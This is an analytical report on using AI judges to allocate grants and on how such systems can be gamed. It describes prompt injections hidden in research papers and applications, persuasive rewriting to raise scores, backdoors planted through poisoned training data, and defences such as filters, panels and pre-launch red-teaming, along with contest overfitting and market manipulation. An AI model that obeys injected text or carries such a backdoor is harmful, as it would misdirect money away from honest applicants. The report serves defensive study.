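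Other reward programmes have also struggled. Submissions to Bugcrowd, a large bounty platform, more than quadrupled during three weeks in March 2026, and most were false alarms or low-quality AI findings, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. HackerOne gave a different reason for the pause in payments from the Internet Bug Bounty, a shared fund for open-source projects. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* quotes it as saying that AI was finding flaws faster than projects could fix them. Node.js had relied on the fund and stopped paying rewards, according to Node.js' *discontinuing security bug bounties*.

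Keeping a reward tiny doesn't prevent a flood of submissions. The computer scientist Donald Knuth has traditionally credited $2.56 to the first person to find an error in certain books of his, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #7* (2026). In *Moratorium*, Knuth announces that he will temporarily not look at error reports submitted after 25 November 2026. AI has let readers send reports faster than he can read them, and a random sample showed that the vast majority of recent reports repeated earlier ones.

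An AI judge would handle much of this reading more easily than people can, and Stanford Impact Labs paid less than $3 per proposal for it. But every extra entry is another chance for the judge to make a mistake. If it rewards 1% of worthless entries and its mistakes are independent, someone who submits 100 of them has a 63% chance of being paid at least once.

Organisers can limit the number of entries per person. In October 2026, curl began limiting each contributor to two open proposals for code changes at a time, whether or not they used AI. In a programme that pays for contributions, such a limit would give people a reason to open more accounts. Fake identities could then be worth as much as they were under quadratic funding, even though the judge doesn't count donors.

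### Why one flaw can help every applicant

The repeated reports to curl and Knuth also show that people who use similar tools can produce similar work. Stenberg's slides give this as a reason for the duplicates, and *High-Quality Chaos* notes that the duplicates match in more detail than human authors could manage. Applicants who ask the same model to improve their applications may likewise converge on whatever it prefers. This is an inference, because the people who reported bugs weren't trying to score well with an AI judge.

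A panel limits the damage from such a preference because its members differ. Suppose a misleading phrase persuades 10 out of 100 human judges to add two points to a project's score. The average rises by only 0.2, and in the example with ten projects, the applicant's share increases from 10% to 10.2%. With a single AI judge, the phrase either adds the full two points or leaves the score unchanged. An applicant with access to the model can test 20 such phrases privately. If each has an independent 10% chance of working, there is an 88% chance that at least one will.

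The applicant's share then rises to 12.2%, and they can use the phrase in every later application until someone fixes the flaw. If they also use the phrase when splitting, and the four pieces score 7 each instead of 5, their share is 28%.

The same phrase also works for anyone who copies it. Viewers of the 2022 video about farming Gitcoin still had to set up wallets and donate, but readers of a post that reveals an AI judge's weakness could exploit it with almost no effort or money. If nine of the ten applicants in the example used the phrase, the honest applicant's share would fall to 8.2%, giving that applicant a good reason to use it in the next round.

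One advantage of a single judge is that organisers who discover the flaw before paying anyone can correct it and rescore every entry for a few dollars each. Optimism could hardly have asked its badgeholders to reread everything.

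## How easily can submitted text sway an AI judge, and what protects it?

An AI judge reads the application, so applicants can try to raise their score through what they write. They can't directly change the result of a quadratic funding formula this way, because the formula uses only donations.

A language model receives its operator's instructions and the submitted material as one sequence of text, then predicts what should follow. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge's verdict as a function of both the material and its context, which includes the scoring criteria. Developers train models to give the operator's instructions priority, but this is a learned tendency that doesn't strictly separate instructions from material. If a sentence in an application looks enough like an instruction from the operator, the model may follow it.

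Prompt injection exploits this confusion. An applicant can also exploit the judge's biases without injecting instructions, by framing the same work more impressively or citing sources that don't exist. Someone with access to a judge's training data can train it to give high scores whenever a particular signal appears, which security researchers call a backdoor. *When AI reviews science* (2026), an overview of attacks on AI peer review, includes examples of all three. They need different defences, because a filter that catches injected instructions won't catch impressive framing, and neither filters nor careful instructions will repair a judge trained on poisoned data.

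Almost all the measurements come from laboratories, and none of the main experiments attacked a system that pays out grants. The closest experiments concern peer review, where authors who want a good score write the document that the judge reads. Al Masoud and colleagues screened 863 works for their survey and selected 45. They considered preprints only if at least one author had more than 5,000 citations, which probably excluded some good recent work.

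### Hidden instructions in research papers

Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) reported that papers from 14 academic institutions in eight countries contained hidden instructions telling AI tools to review them favourably. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*, *Nature* then found 18 such preprints, whose authors listed 44 institutions in 11 countries. The reports don't establish that any of these attempts led to a better review.

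Conferences treated the practice as misconduct. ICML, a large machine learning conference, compared it to bribery in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). ICML had forbidden reviewers to write reviews with AI, but argued that offering a bribe is wrong even if the reviewer isn't allowed to take it. ICML announced that it would scan papers submitted to its 2026 conference with prompt-injection detectors.

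ICML's organisers also used hidden prompts. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* reports that they put the prompts in every submitted paper and identified hundreds of reviewers who were using AI against the rules. The organisers' own *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that they rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because of violations by 398 reviewers who had also submitted papers.

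This is probably the best field evidence that injected text works. The reviewers chose their own AI tools, and those tools followed the hidden text often enough to expose hundreds of people. But the organisers only needed the tools to leave a recognisable mark in the review, and a model may follow a harmless request like that more readily than a demand for a high score.

### How often injected instructions work

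Maloyan and Namiot (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested five judges on four kinds of task. They counted an attack as successful if it moved the score by at least two points or changed the verdict. Their best method used the judge's responses to improve the attack automatically. It succeeded 73.8% of the time against Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, and a little under half the time against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Even an undisguised instruction worked on the two larger models about 30% of the time.

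Some of these attacks assumed access to the judge's instructions, which an applicant wouldn't normally have. Across all models and tasks, the best method succeeded 68.5% of the time with that access and 53.2% when the attacker could write only the submission.

The figures are less precise than they appear. Averages that should cover the same trials differ by up to two percentage points between tables. The reported margins of error are also too narrow. For one result based on 200 trials, Maloyan and Namiot give a margin of 4.2 points, but it should be about 7.

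In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test with 15 attacks, 8 defences and 13 models. They gave the judges deliberately poor answers to tasks ranging from translation to mathematics, then measured whether an attack improved the result. The strongest attack, which combined several simpler ones, succeeded in 94.6% of cases when four judges scored translations one at a time, and in 51.1% when they compared the attacked translation with a good one.

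Both figures overstate the harm. The first counts any increase in score, however small. It also adjusts for changes in the quality of the text, so an attack that damages the text counts as a success if the score stays the same. The second includes comparisons that the judge would have got wrong without an attack, and a judge that guessed at random would fail 50% of the time. Attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 82.8% of the time, but the average gain was equivalent to only 1.2 points out of 10.

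In comparisons, attacks succeeded about 70% of the time for summarising text and 74% for summarising code, but only 28–31% for logic, mathematics and factual questions. A grant application is more like the summaries, because there is no single correct answer to check it against.

Two studies tested newer models. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) hid an instruction in 898 conference papers and had 12 AI models review them. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) used 300 pairs of answers to questions. The worse answer in each pair had an added false assurance addressed to the evaluator.

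| Judge | Tested by | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | Maloyan and Namiot | Score moves by two points or verdict changes | 73.8% |
| GPT-4 | Maloyan and Namiot | Same | 45.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | Maloyan and Namiot | Same | 42.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Li, Xiong and colleagues | Paper rises from below 8 to at least 8 out of 10 | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | Li, Xiong and colleagues | Same | 1.8% |
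| Qwen3.5-4B | Subramanian | Correct verdict reverses | 77.3% |
| GPT-5.6 | Subramanian | Same | 2.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | Subramanian | Same | 0.4% |

Simple injections now sway the best models much less often than they swayed earlier ones. In the fairest comparison, a plain instruction worked on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus about 30% of the time, and the rate is now about 2% or less. The tasks and definitions differ, but the drop is too large for those differences to explain all of it. The attack can even backfire. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, chose correctly 74.6% of the time without the false assurance and 88.1% with it, apparently because it treated the assurance as a sign of a bad answer.

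These results don't cover an applicant who keeps trying variations against the same judge. Subramanian used three fixed texts and told every judge to ignore claims about grading.

Cheap models are also still vulnerable, and a fund that has to score thousands of links has a good reason to use them. Subramanian tested 14 "decision models", which return probabilities without writing any text. One of them cost about a sixteenth as much as GPT-5.6 with reasoning on a task where both did about equally well. The false assurance reversed none of the correct verdicts from DReX-Max, the safest decision model, but 49% of those from Mercury-Decide, the most vulnerable. On one of the two benchmarks used for the attack, the two models' accuracy without the attack was almost identical, at 88.3% and 88.5%, so an organiser who chose between them by accuracy could easily pick the more vulnerable one.

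### Persuasion without hidden text

An applicant can raise an AI judge's score without using hidden prompts. In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) had an AI system rewrite research papers to get higher scores from an AI reviewer. The system could change the abstract, the discussion and the description of the paper's contribution, but not the data, figures, equations or results. In each of up to eight rounds, it read the reviews, revised the paper and kept the changes that helped.

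The scores rose by an average of 1.21 points out of 10, and 75.1% of papers gained at least one point. Claude Sonnet 4 raised its scores by 1.47 points, Sonnet 4.5 by 1.24 and GPT-5-mini by 0.91. Suppose a $100,000 fund pays ten projects in proportion to their scores, and all ten start at 4.18, Sonnet 4.5's average before the rewriting. If one project then gains 1.24 points, its payment rises from $10,000 to about $12,600, even though it has done no more work.

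Some of this gain may be deserved, because clearer writing helps a reviewer understand what a paper contributes. An AI agent that revised papers over several rounds without trying to game the reviewer still gained 0.55 to 0.90 points. A single rewrite after one round of feedback gained only 0.25 to 0.33, so repeated access to the judge seems to matter more than good prose.

Other changes in the reviews are harder to defend. One reviewer gave a paper 3 out of 10 and complained that it used only two datasets. After the rewrite, the paper described the same two datasets as complementary, the reviewer listed this as a strength, and the score rose to 6. Reframing a paper generally worked better than polishing its sentences. Emphasising strengths made the reviews more positive in 86% of rounds, while attempts to answer criticism made them harsher in 32%.

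Rewriting could raise the scores of papers with concrete gaps in their evidence only to around 5.0–5.5. The effect varies between studies. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites another experiment in which rewriting papers without changing the science raised their scores by an average of 0.45 points.

Yang and colleagues used reviewers from 2025, but more recent judges are also sensitive to presentation. In Subramanian's tests, fake citations changed about 30% of verdicts for every judge that writes text, including Opus 5.5 with reasoning. The same judges were much better at noticing bad arguments. When the better answer contained an inserted fallacy, Opus 5.5 correctly changed its verdict 93% of the time.

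Tone had the largest effect. Rewriting the better answer to sound angry, fearful or sad changed between 58% and 91% of verdicts. Two models checked whether the rewrites preserved the substance, and in almost every set at least 83% passed. Applicants can't edit rivals' applications to exploit this effect, but it could be unfair to honest applicants. A maintainer who writes angrily about years of unpaid work might lose to someone with a worse project and a calmer style.

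### Judges that learned from poisoned data

In *BADJUDGE*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in AI judges by inserting a rare word into some of the training answers and labelling those answers with the top score. When they did this to 1% of the training data, the average score for answers containing the word rose from 1.4 to 4.6 out of 5, and 81% of them received the top score.

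That result assumes an attacker who can choose which training examples to alter, rewrite them and change their scores. With about 100,000 examples, 1% means roughly 1,000 altered entries. An outsider who can only publish text online and hope a developer collects it has much less power. Even with 10% of the data poisoned, such an attacker raised the average score from 1.31 to 2.33 with the rare word, and didn't raise it at all with subtler signals. An annotator who could write and label examples, but not choose which ones went into training, did better, raising the average to between 1.7 and 4.6, depending on the signal.

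A fund that uses a large company's model is therefore mainly exposed to the weakest form of this attack. The stronger forms could affect a fund that trains its own judge or downloads one that a stranger has adapted.

Tong and colleagues found a remedy that takes little computation. They took two poisoned judges trained from the same base model and averaged their weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The share of poisoned answers that received the top score fell from 93.8% to zero, and agreement with another model's scores on normal answers rose from 45% to 54%. Further training on clean data reduced the share to 6%, but agreement fell to 35%. Adding worked examples to the judge's instructions reduced the share only to 75%.

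Averaging requires access to the weights, so a fund that rents a closed model can't use it. An attacker who expected averaging might also design a backdoor to survive it.

### Filtering and rewriting submissions

Li, Xu and colleagues tested their eight defences on AI judges that score translations. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 59.7% of the time. The last column of the table shows the share of honest submissions that each filter accepted or, for the other defences, how well they preserved normal scores.

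| Defence | Attacks that still succeeded | Normal judging preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for statistically unusual text | 27.7% | 43.3% |
| The same filter, applied passage by passage | 21.7% | 40.0% |
| Second model that looks for attacks | 27.3% | 66.7% |
| Breaking words into unusual pieces | 16.8% | 29.7% |
| Markers around the submission | 61.1% | 93.4% |
| Repeating the instructions after the submission | 63.8% | 92.2% |
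| Warning the judge about attacks | 61.8% | 93.0% |
| Strict format that separates instructions from submissions | 59.8% | 84.1% |

The strict format did slightly better than the table suggests, because the attacks it was tested against succeeded about 66% of the time without it. The other defences either made normal judging much worse or barely reduced attacks.

The second model had the best balance and needs one extra model call per submission. But if 5 out of 100 applicants attacked the judge, this filter would reject about 32 of the 95 honest applications at the rate in the table. That is a worse error rate than Gitcoin's in round 14, when it wrongly flagged at least 18% of real donors. The filter's performance also varied widely between languages, so it might do much better or worse on grant applications. An organiser could ask people to check the flagged entries instead of rejecting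 them, but they would have more to read.

Attackers can also adapt to filters. Maloyan and Namiot tested a statistical filter, a list of suspicious phrases and a trained classifier. Their best attack got past each filter 58–68% of the time. It got past all three together 42% of the time, compared with 18.5% for an undisguised instruction.

A filter that rejects a third of honest applications would almost certainly do more harm than good for a judge like GPT-5.6, which rarely follows simple injections. Such filters also don't address persuasive framing, because the changes Yang and colleagues made are normal academic writing and break no rules.

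Tong and colleagues object on principle to rewriting every submission before the judge sees it. Although this treats everyone the same, it can remove features of honest work that a judge is supposed to evaluate. The most similar defence in the table, breaking words into unusual pieces, stopped the most attacks but preserved less than a third of normal judging.

A more careful version would have a model restate each application in the same neutral style. This might reduce both the penalty for an angry tone and the advantage of polished prose. But the rewriting model also reads the injected text, and it could easily preserve a misleading framing. If the applicant calls two datasets complementary, a faithful summary will probably do the same. These are inferences, because none of the studies tested this kind of rewriting on applications.

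### Extracting facts before scoring

A stronger separation would use two models. The first reads the application and fills in a form, with entries such as the software's licence, its latest release and the projects that depend on it. The second reads only the form and scores it. An injected instruction then can't reach the second model unless the first one copies it, and the form leaves out most of the persuasive framing.

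Subramanian's experiments provide indirect evidence for this idea. Some judges received a trusted answer to each question and had to decide only whether a submission agreed with it. Without the trusted answer, the decision model Jev lost 12.9 percentage points of accuracy when the worse answer was also the more elaborate one. With it, Jev lost only 0.1 points.

Giving the judge a trusted answer failed when there was no single correct answer. On questions that tested whether a response followed precise instructions, a small decision model called Kev-4B was right 28% of the time with a trusted answer and 50% of the time with a checklist. No organiser has a trusted answer for how much a software library is worth to Ethereum.

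A checklist is a more realistic option for grants. It replaces one overall judgment with several yes-or-no questions, which a model wrote for about $0.16 per 1,000 tasks. With a checklist, the false assurance worked less often on eight of the nine most vulnerable decision models. But the success rate of a different injected text rose from 5% to 22% on DReX-Max, the safest model in the earlier test.

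An attacker who knew about the form would aim at the first model instead. They could try to inject instructions into it, or state something false and hope it was recorded as fact. The first model could take its facts from the code and public registries instead of the application to avoid this. But applicants would then have a reason to produce whatever the form counts, as people did with fake packages at tea.

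### Several judges instead of one

Maloyan and Namiot also tested panels of models that decided by majority vote or by the median score. Their best attack succeeded 47.6% of the time against three models of the same type and 39.4% against three models of different types. The rate fell to 26.8% against a mixed panel of five models and 19.3% against one of seven.

These are the best results for any defence in the study, but they need explaining. A majority vote helps only if each judge resists the attack more than half the time. The best attack succeeded 58.6% of the time on average across the five judges tested. If seven such judges made independent mistakes, a majority would fall for it 68% of the time, not 19.3%.

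One likely reason for the difference is that the attacks were tuned to one model and worked less well on others. For example, attacks developed on one of the two larger models succeeded against the other only 32% of the time. The panels also needed 60% agreement to decide, so some attacks that would otherwise have succeeded may have ended in ties. The study describes only five models, so a panel of seven must have repeated some of them or included models the study doesn't name. An attacker who tuned a submission against the whole panel might succeed considerably more often than 19.3% of the time.

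Panels should work much better with judges that already resist injection. If an attack sways each of three judges 2.3% of the time and their mistakes are independent, it will sway a majority only about 0.16% of the time.

Panels of judges offer less protection against biases that the judges share. Fake citations changed about 30% of verdicts for all the text-writing judges in Subramanian's tests. A majority vote of seven judges would reduce that rate to about 13% if they made these mistakes independently, but it would stay at 30% if they all made the same mistakes. Yang and colleagues found that papers rewritten to please one reviewer also did better with another, which suggests the true figure for persuasive writing is somewhere in between.

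At similar prices, repeating Stanford Impact Labs' AI ranking with seven models would cost about $1,400, still less than half as much as its usual process.

### Attacking the judge before launch

Subramanian recommends measuring a model's resistance to injection before exposing it to text from users. General rankings of decision models predicted how accurately the models would judge but didn't measure whether they could be manipulated, so organisers have to test for manipulation themselves.

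A basic test would cost about $16 at Subramanian's price of $6.76 per 1,000 judgments for GPT-5.6 with reasoning. Trying three attacks on 300 pairs of answers, with each pair shown in both orders, takes 1,800 judgments, plus another 600 without an attack for comparison. Testing grant applications would cost more because they are longer. Organisers could also test for persuasion by rewriting old applications without changing the facts and checking whether the scores change.

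Testing can also show how to improve the judge's instructions. Li, Xu and colleagues found that the same attack succeeded against Mistral-7B, a small open model, 37.5% of the time with one widely used set of instructions and 96.3% with another. They then replaced parts of the second set one at a time and kept the changes that weakened the attack, which reduced its success rate to 14.2%.

The improvement was smaller for an attack they hadn't used during this process. The combined attack's success rate against Mistral-7B fell from 87.1% to 38.3%. OpenChat, the model they had used to develop the new instructions, became slightly more vulnerable, with the average success rate across three attacks rising from 2.1% to 6.1%. The new instructions also tell the judge to write its own answer before reading the others, which makes sense for a translation but not for a software project.

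A judge that passes a standard test may still be vulnerable to someone who studies it. Li, Xu and colleagues tried several known attacks on PAI-Judge, a commercial service from Alibaba, and the scores hardly changed. They then used an automated search that learned from the scores the service returned, and altered the submission further when the search alone didn't work reliably. Different versions of the same flawed answer then received overall scores from about 4 to 8 out of 10. On a second version of the service, some of the altered submissions scored only about 1. This was a single example, so it doesn't show how often such an attack would work.

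Both this search and the rewriting system of Yang and colleagues depended on repeated feedback. An organiser can remove that feedback by scoring each application only once, after the deadline. Applicants can still practise on a similar model, but what they learn may not transfer to the real judge. If the organiser uses a public model and publishes its instructions, applicants can practise on an exact copy.

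## Can the jurors, contests and markets that steer an AI allocator be gamed?

An AI allocator copies human judgments, so an attacker who can't fool the model could still influence the people it learns from. In Deep Funding, jurors' comparisons define the right answers, a contest ranks models by how closely they match those answers, and a prediction market turns forecasts of those answers into payments. There is no documented attack on the jury or the market. But contestants have described in detail how they exploited the contest's scoring, and the jurors' data suggest that a few answers could change the payments considerably.

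### How reliable were the jurors?

In the trial, about 45 invited jurors made roughly 650 comparisons over nine months. Niemerg reports in *Lessons from Building Verdict* that jurors disagreed 40% of the time about which project should rank higher, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. If every juror has the same chance of siding with the majority on every pair, a 40% disagreement rate implies that this chance is about 72%.

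Individual jurors seemed more consistent. In *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, Gasquez analysed 407 of the comparisons and found no juror who ranked A above B, B above C and C above A. But this is a weak test, because the median juror made only 12 comparisons. If the pairs were random, all 37 jurors in the data together would have had only about one chance to contradict themselves this way. Also, 78.5% of the pairs were judged by only one juror and so had no second opinion.

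In the median juror's answer, one project was worth five times as much as the other. After the organisers fitted weights to all the answers, the median ratio was only 1.8. Niemerg concludes that jurors exaggerated differences roughly threefold, but disagreement among jurors alone could explain most of the gap. If every juror answers "5x" and 72% favour the same project, the opposing answers partly cancel and the fitted ratio is about 2.

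A few answers had a very large effect. One juror rated Solidity 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing Ethereum programs. Combined with the other comparisons, this gave Solidity about 25% of all funding, and Niemerg couldn't tell whether the juror intended this. A contestant's fit to 374 of the comparisons gave Solidity only 10.5% (*Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*), so the result also depends heavily on which answers are included and how they are combined.

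Gasquez tested this by removing one juror at a time. Removing one juror's 17 comparisons, about 4% of the data, changed the projects' weights by an average of 33.5%. Removing any other juror changed them by less than 6%.

A juror who wanted to favour a project would therefore help it most by giving extreme answers. The trial app accepted multipliers up to 1,024, according to *deepfunding jury analysis* (2025). Suppose nine jurors consider project A twice as valuable as project B, and a tenth answers 999. Minimising the squared errors in the logarithms of these ratios gives a fitted ratio of 3.7, which raises A's share of the two projects' combined money from 67% to 79%. Huber loss limits the influence of answers far from the fit. If the limit applies to answers more than a factor of 2.7 away, the fitted ratio is 2.2 and A's share is 69%. In the trial, the market used Huber loss but the contest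 used squared errors.

Huber loss helps less when a project has few other comparisons to balance an extreme one. In June 2026 the organisers released 171 comparisons from the $350,000 round, covering 59 of the 98 projects. In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, one contestant reported that fitting them directly gave "implausibly large weights" to a few projects, such as Vyper, a programming language, and Viem, a code library. Another contestant, Ash, treated the high weights for those two projects as evidence of what jurors valued. With so few comparisons, it is hard to say who was right.

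### An open jury and a committee of three

In the $350,000 round, anyone with an ENS name can be a juror, though Human Passport treats such a name as almost no evidence of a real person. Jurors choose the three repositories they consider most valuable, and the app adds seven others at random. They can swap any of these for another random one. A biased juror can therefore always include their own project. The trial app instead chose both projects in each pair at random.

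*Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, the organisers' spring 2026 update, reports roughly 200 comparisons of main repositories, or about four per project. A juror who makes the required ten comparisons among ten projects judges each one about twice. Two accounts could therefore add about four judgments on a favoured project, as many as the average project had received from everyone else.

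The committee of Andrew Coathup, Conor Svenson and Devansh Mehta is supposed to prevent this by accepting only judgments with strong written reasons. That should exclude careless answers, but a language model can write a good argument for almost any verdict. The committee would also have to recognise when several accounts belong to one person.

All three committee members have ties to projects in the round. Coathup and Svenson are from the Dev Tools Guild, one of the three groups whose repositories entered without checks. Mehta helps run Deep Funding, which added its own repository. Nothing suggests that any of them has favoured a project. The organisers call the committee a stopgap, acknowledge that it holds significant power and have asked for advice on its design. One of their measures of success is the share of judgments the committee accepts, but the update gives no figure.

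Niemerg proposes another way to find jurors, which is to require at least one person from each project to complete the evaluation before the project can receive money. Niemerg argues that this is fair, because the projects benefit from the round, and that it would bring in people who know the software well. If all 98 projects took part, they would supply 980 comparisons, nearly five times as many as the organisers had in the spring.

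But each of these jurors would gain by overrating their own project and underrating its rivals. Some of Optimism's badgeholders had a similar conflict of interest when they recommended payments for their own applications. Niemerg even considers it an advantage that maintainers would evaluate their own projects.

More data would limit one biased juror's influence, since the average project would appear in 20 comparisons and that juror would typically make only two of them. But if most jurors exaggerated, the projects with honest jurors would lose money. The organisers could stop people from judging their own projects, but jurors could still mark down competitors or agree to favour each other's projects.

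### When jurors see the AI's answer first

Honest jurors can also repeat an AI's assessment without realising it. The juror app bases its suggestions on the Gasquez weights, which appear to come from Arbitron, Gasquez's tool for having several language models compare projects.

Niemerg also used the weights for the project summaries. The model that wrote each summary was given the project's rank and examples of how to describe projects of different importance. This was meant to replace promotional language with facts, but even jurors who ignored the suggested answer still read a description written to match the AI-based ranking.

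Attackers could also exploit the summaries, which draw on each project's README, an introductory file that its owner writes. An owner could overpraise the project there or inject instructions to try to influence the jurors through the model. This is an inference, and the ranking would probably limit the effect of a boastful README.

The circularity is clearer for dependencies, where contestants trained models to predict how maintainers would edit the weights an AI had assigned to them. One model in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* got 60% of its predictive gain from a dependency's rank in those weights and another 17% from two other measures based on them. Its author calls it "essentially a rank-calibrator". It scored well largely by predicting that people would keep the AI's order.

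The maintainers did make changes, though. Anas found that the AI's weights for three projects differed from the final answers by a total of 1.037. This counts every change twice, because money taken from one dependency goes to another, so the edits moved an average of about 17% of each project's dependency money. We don't know what the maintainers would have chosen if they had started with a blank form.

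The trial provides some evidence that AI can predict experts' answers without influencing them. Its jurors saw no AI suggestions, and Gasquez's Arbitron comparisons led the public leaderboard for most of the contest without using any of the jurors' answers. Some of the later agreement between jurors and models would therefore probably have occurred without the suggestions. The organisers could measure how much the suggestions add by hiding them from a random half of the jurors, but Niemerg doesn't report such a test.

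### What a high contest score means

The dependency contest asked for weights on 3,677 links across 83 projects. About a week before it ended, the organisers released the jury's answers for three projects (checkpointz, prysm and hardhat). Ash added up one model's errors on these projects and divided by three, which gave 0.4014, close to the 0.4007 shown on the public leaderboard. The leaderboard score was apparently based on only these three projects and left out the other 80, which had 96% of the links.

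Ash later submitted two sets of weights that differed only for those 80 projects, and both scored 0.0753. Anas copied the released answers for the three projects, which reduced the error almost to zero, and confirmed that changing the others had no effect.

A good leaderboard score can be misleading. The model that relied on the AI's ranking scored 0.0175 on the public leaderboard, but it did worse on projects it hadn't seen than leaving the AI's weights unchanged. Its author trained it on two of the three projects at a time and tested it on the third. The errors from those tests work out at about 0.63 per project, compared with about 0.35 for the unchanged weights, although three tests are too few to measure the difference precisely.

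In the contest for the main repositories, one contestant reached first place by copying the 50 released weights and giving the other 48 projects almost nothing. This worked because the public score counted any money for those 48 as an error. If the organisers had paid projects according to these weights, as they did with the winning model's weights in the trial, almost half the projects would have received almost nothing.

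Omniacs.DAO, a team of contestants, may have encountered the same quirk earlier. In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, the team reports that its error fell from 0.3626 to 0.3275 when it gave zero to roughly the last 30 projects on its list. The team concluded that the jury disliked spreading money over minor projects. A simpler explanation is that the public answers didn't yet include many of those 30 or so projects.

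Omniacs gave the problem to ChatGPT and Grok, and the chatbots suggested using the leaderboard as feedback. The team changed some weights, submitted them and kept the changes that improved the score. This can reveal answers the organisers haven't released. Suppose the score is the sum of all errors, and a contestant raises one project's originality from 50% to 60%. If the total error falls by the full 10 points, the correct answer must be at least 60%, and a few more submissions would locate it.

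In the originality contest, the team submitted all zeros, all ones and all halves, which helped it work out the scoring formula. It then took first place for a time by giving every project 76%. That score may be close to the average, but giving it to every project can't distinguish an original program from a copy.

This is overfitting, which means fitting a model so closely to known answers that it does worse on new ones. It was within the rules and wasn't fraud. The organisers released the answers themselves, and contestants had to publish their methods to qualify for prizes.

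Omniacs' use of dummy accounts in the trial is closer to a sybil attack. One reviewer mentioned these accounts when the committee awarded the team $2,000 for its write-up, which several reviewers considered useful for improving future contests. Extra accounts can help in a contest because each entry is another chance at a prize. *Deep Funding* presents the market as a solution, since its payouts depend on the money behind a prediction, and splitting $100 between two accounts gives no advantage.

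### What the hidden answers showed

A good way to detect overfitting is to rank the models on answers that contestants have never seen. In the trial, the organisers appear to have held back about 220 of the 628 comparisons they later published.

Overfitting had mixed results. One contestant's neural network was in the top ten on the provisional leaderboard but scored no points on the final one, which the contestant blamed on overfitting. Another team joined five hours before the deadline and briefly took first place with a simple model it knew was overfitted. A reviewer later wrote that it "didn't achieve great results". Omniacs deliberately overfitted to the public leaderboard and still finished sixth (*Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*).

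Omniacs may have done well because the hidden answers came from the same jurors as the public ones, so a model that had learned those jurors' habits would have had an advantage on both. The hidden test therefore shows how well a model predicts these jurors, but not whether other experts would agree with them.

The $350,000 round has no comparable results. The contest for the main repositories closed on 19 June 2026, and one contestant wrote afterwards that they were still waiting for the final ranking.

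### Do manipulators only enrich traders?

The market decides the payments in this round, so a project could try to raise its own price. The organisers argue that this makes the system more resilient, because the project would lose money to traders who bet against it.

Their example uses originality, the share of funding a project keeps. An UP token pays the originality score jurors set, as a fraction of a dollar, and a DOWN token pays the rest of the dollar. A project buys UP tokens until the market puts its originality at 100%. The jurors then set it at 80%, so each UP token pays 80 cents and each DOWN token pays 20 cents. The project loses up to 20 cents per token, and traders who bought DOWN tokens for less than 20 cents make a profit.

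This leaves out the extra funding. At its 3.1% weight at the time of the update, go-ethereum would keep $8,680 at 80% originality and $10,850 at 100%, a gain of $2,170. If the price rose evenly from 80 cents to $1 as it bought tokens, the project would lose an average of 10 cents per token. It would have to buy 21,700 tokens, for about $19,500, before its losses cancelled out the gain.

An originality score of 100% would look suspicious, but a small increase in a project's main weight would be harder to notice. Each percentage point of that weight is worth $3,500 to the project and its dependencies. Total trading volume was only about $1,500 by the time of the update.

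Suppose a project spends another $1,500 on its own tokens, raising its weight from 3.1% to 4.1%. At an average price of 3.6 cents, it gets about 41,700 tokens. If the jury then gives the project 3.1%, it loses half a cent per token, or $208, but receives an extra $3,500. Even if the tokens became worthless, the project would gain $2,000 overall.

Whether $1,500 could move the price that far depends on liquidity, the supply of tokens and money that the organisers provide for others to trade against. The table assumes enough liquidity that raising a project's weight by one point takes 700,000 tokens. It also assumes that the price rises evenly, nobody trades against the project and the jury gives it 3.1%.

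| Increase in weight | Cost of tokens | Loss when the jury decides | Extra funding | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | $11,725 | $875 | $1,750 | $875 gain |
| 1 point | $25,200 | $3,500 | $3,500 | $0 |
| 2 points | $57,400 | $14,000 | $7,000 | $7,000 loss |

Halving the increase halves the extra funding but cuts the loss to a quarter. So if nobody trades against the project, a small enough increase is profitable however much liquidity there is. To make every increase above a tenth of a point unprofitable, the organisers would have to supply so much liquidity that a full-point increase would cost about $252,000, or 72% of the fund.

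Honest traders would then find it just as expensive to correct a wrong price. But prices swing wildly when there is too little liquidity, so the organisers want to explore a trading formula that adjusts liquidity automatically.

Other traders could stop the manipulation by selling the overpriced tokens. But in the $1,500 example, they would make only $208 between them, and they would have to research the project, tie up their money until the market settles and risk the jury agreeing with the higher price. They might also have no time to react, because the organisers plan to base payments on market prices at the end of the round and their update mentions no protection against a last-minute purchase.

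Some traders wouldn't risk their own money, because Seer, which runs the market, gives trading credits to people who perform well. Recipients keep any profit, and if they lose, they return only what is left. The organisers also planned to use the contest to find people for these credits, so someone could in principle earn them by overfitting. If that person used the credits to support a friend's project, Seer would bear the loss.

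The jury also has to be independent. If a project bought tokens and used its own jurors to raise its final weight to 4.1%, it would also make money on the tokens, and the traders who had bet against it would lose. Niemerg's proposal to recruit a juror from every project would make this manipulation easier.

In the *Deep Funding* design, the originality market settles only for projects that the jury evaluates. If the jury doesn't evaluate a project, neither the UP nor the DOWN tokens pay anything, so nobody profits from having bet against an inflated score. Traders and projects therefore mustn't know in advance which scores the jury will check.

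So the organisers' claim holds if all of these conditions are met:

- The project bets its own money and expects to lose more than it gains in funding.
- Informed traders have enough money and time to correct the price before it determines the payments.
- The jury is likely to evaluate the project, and the project can't influence the result.

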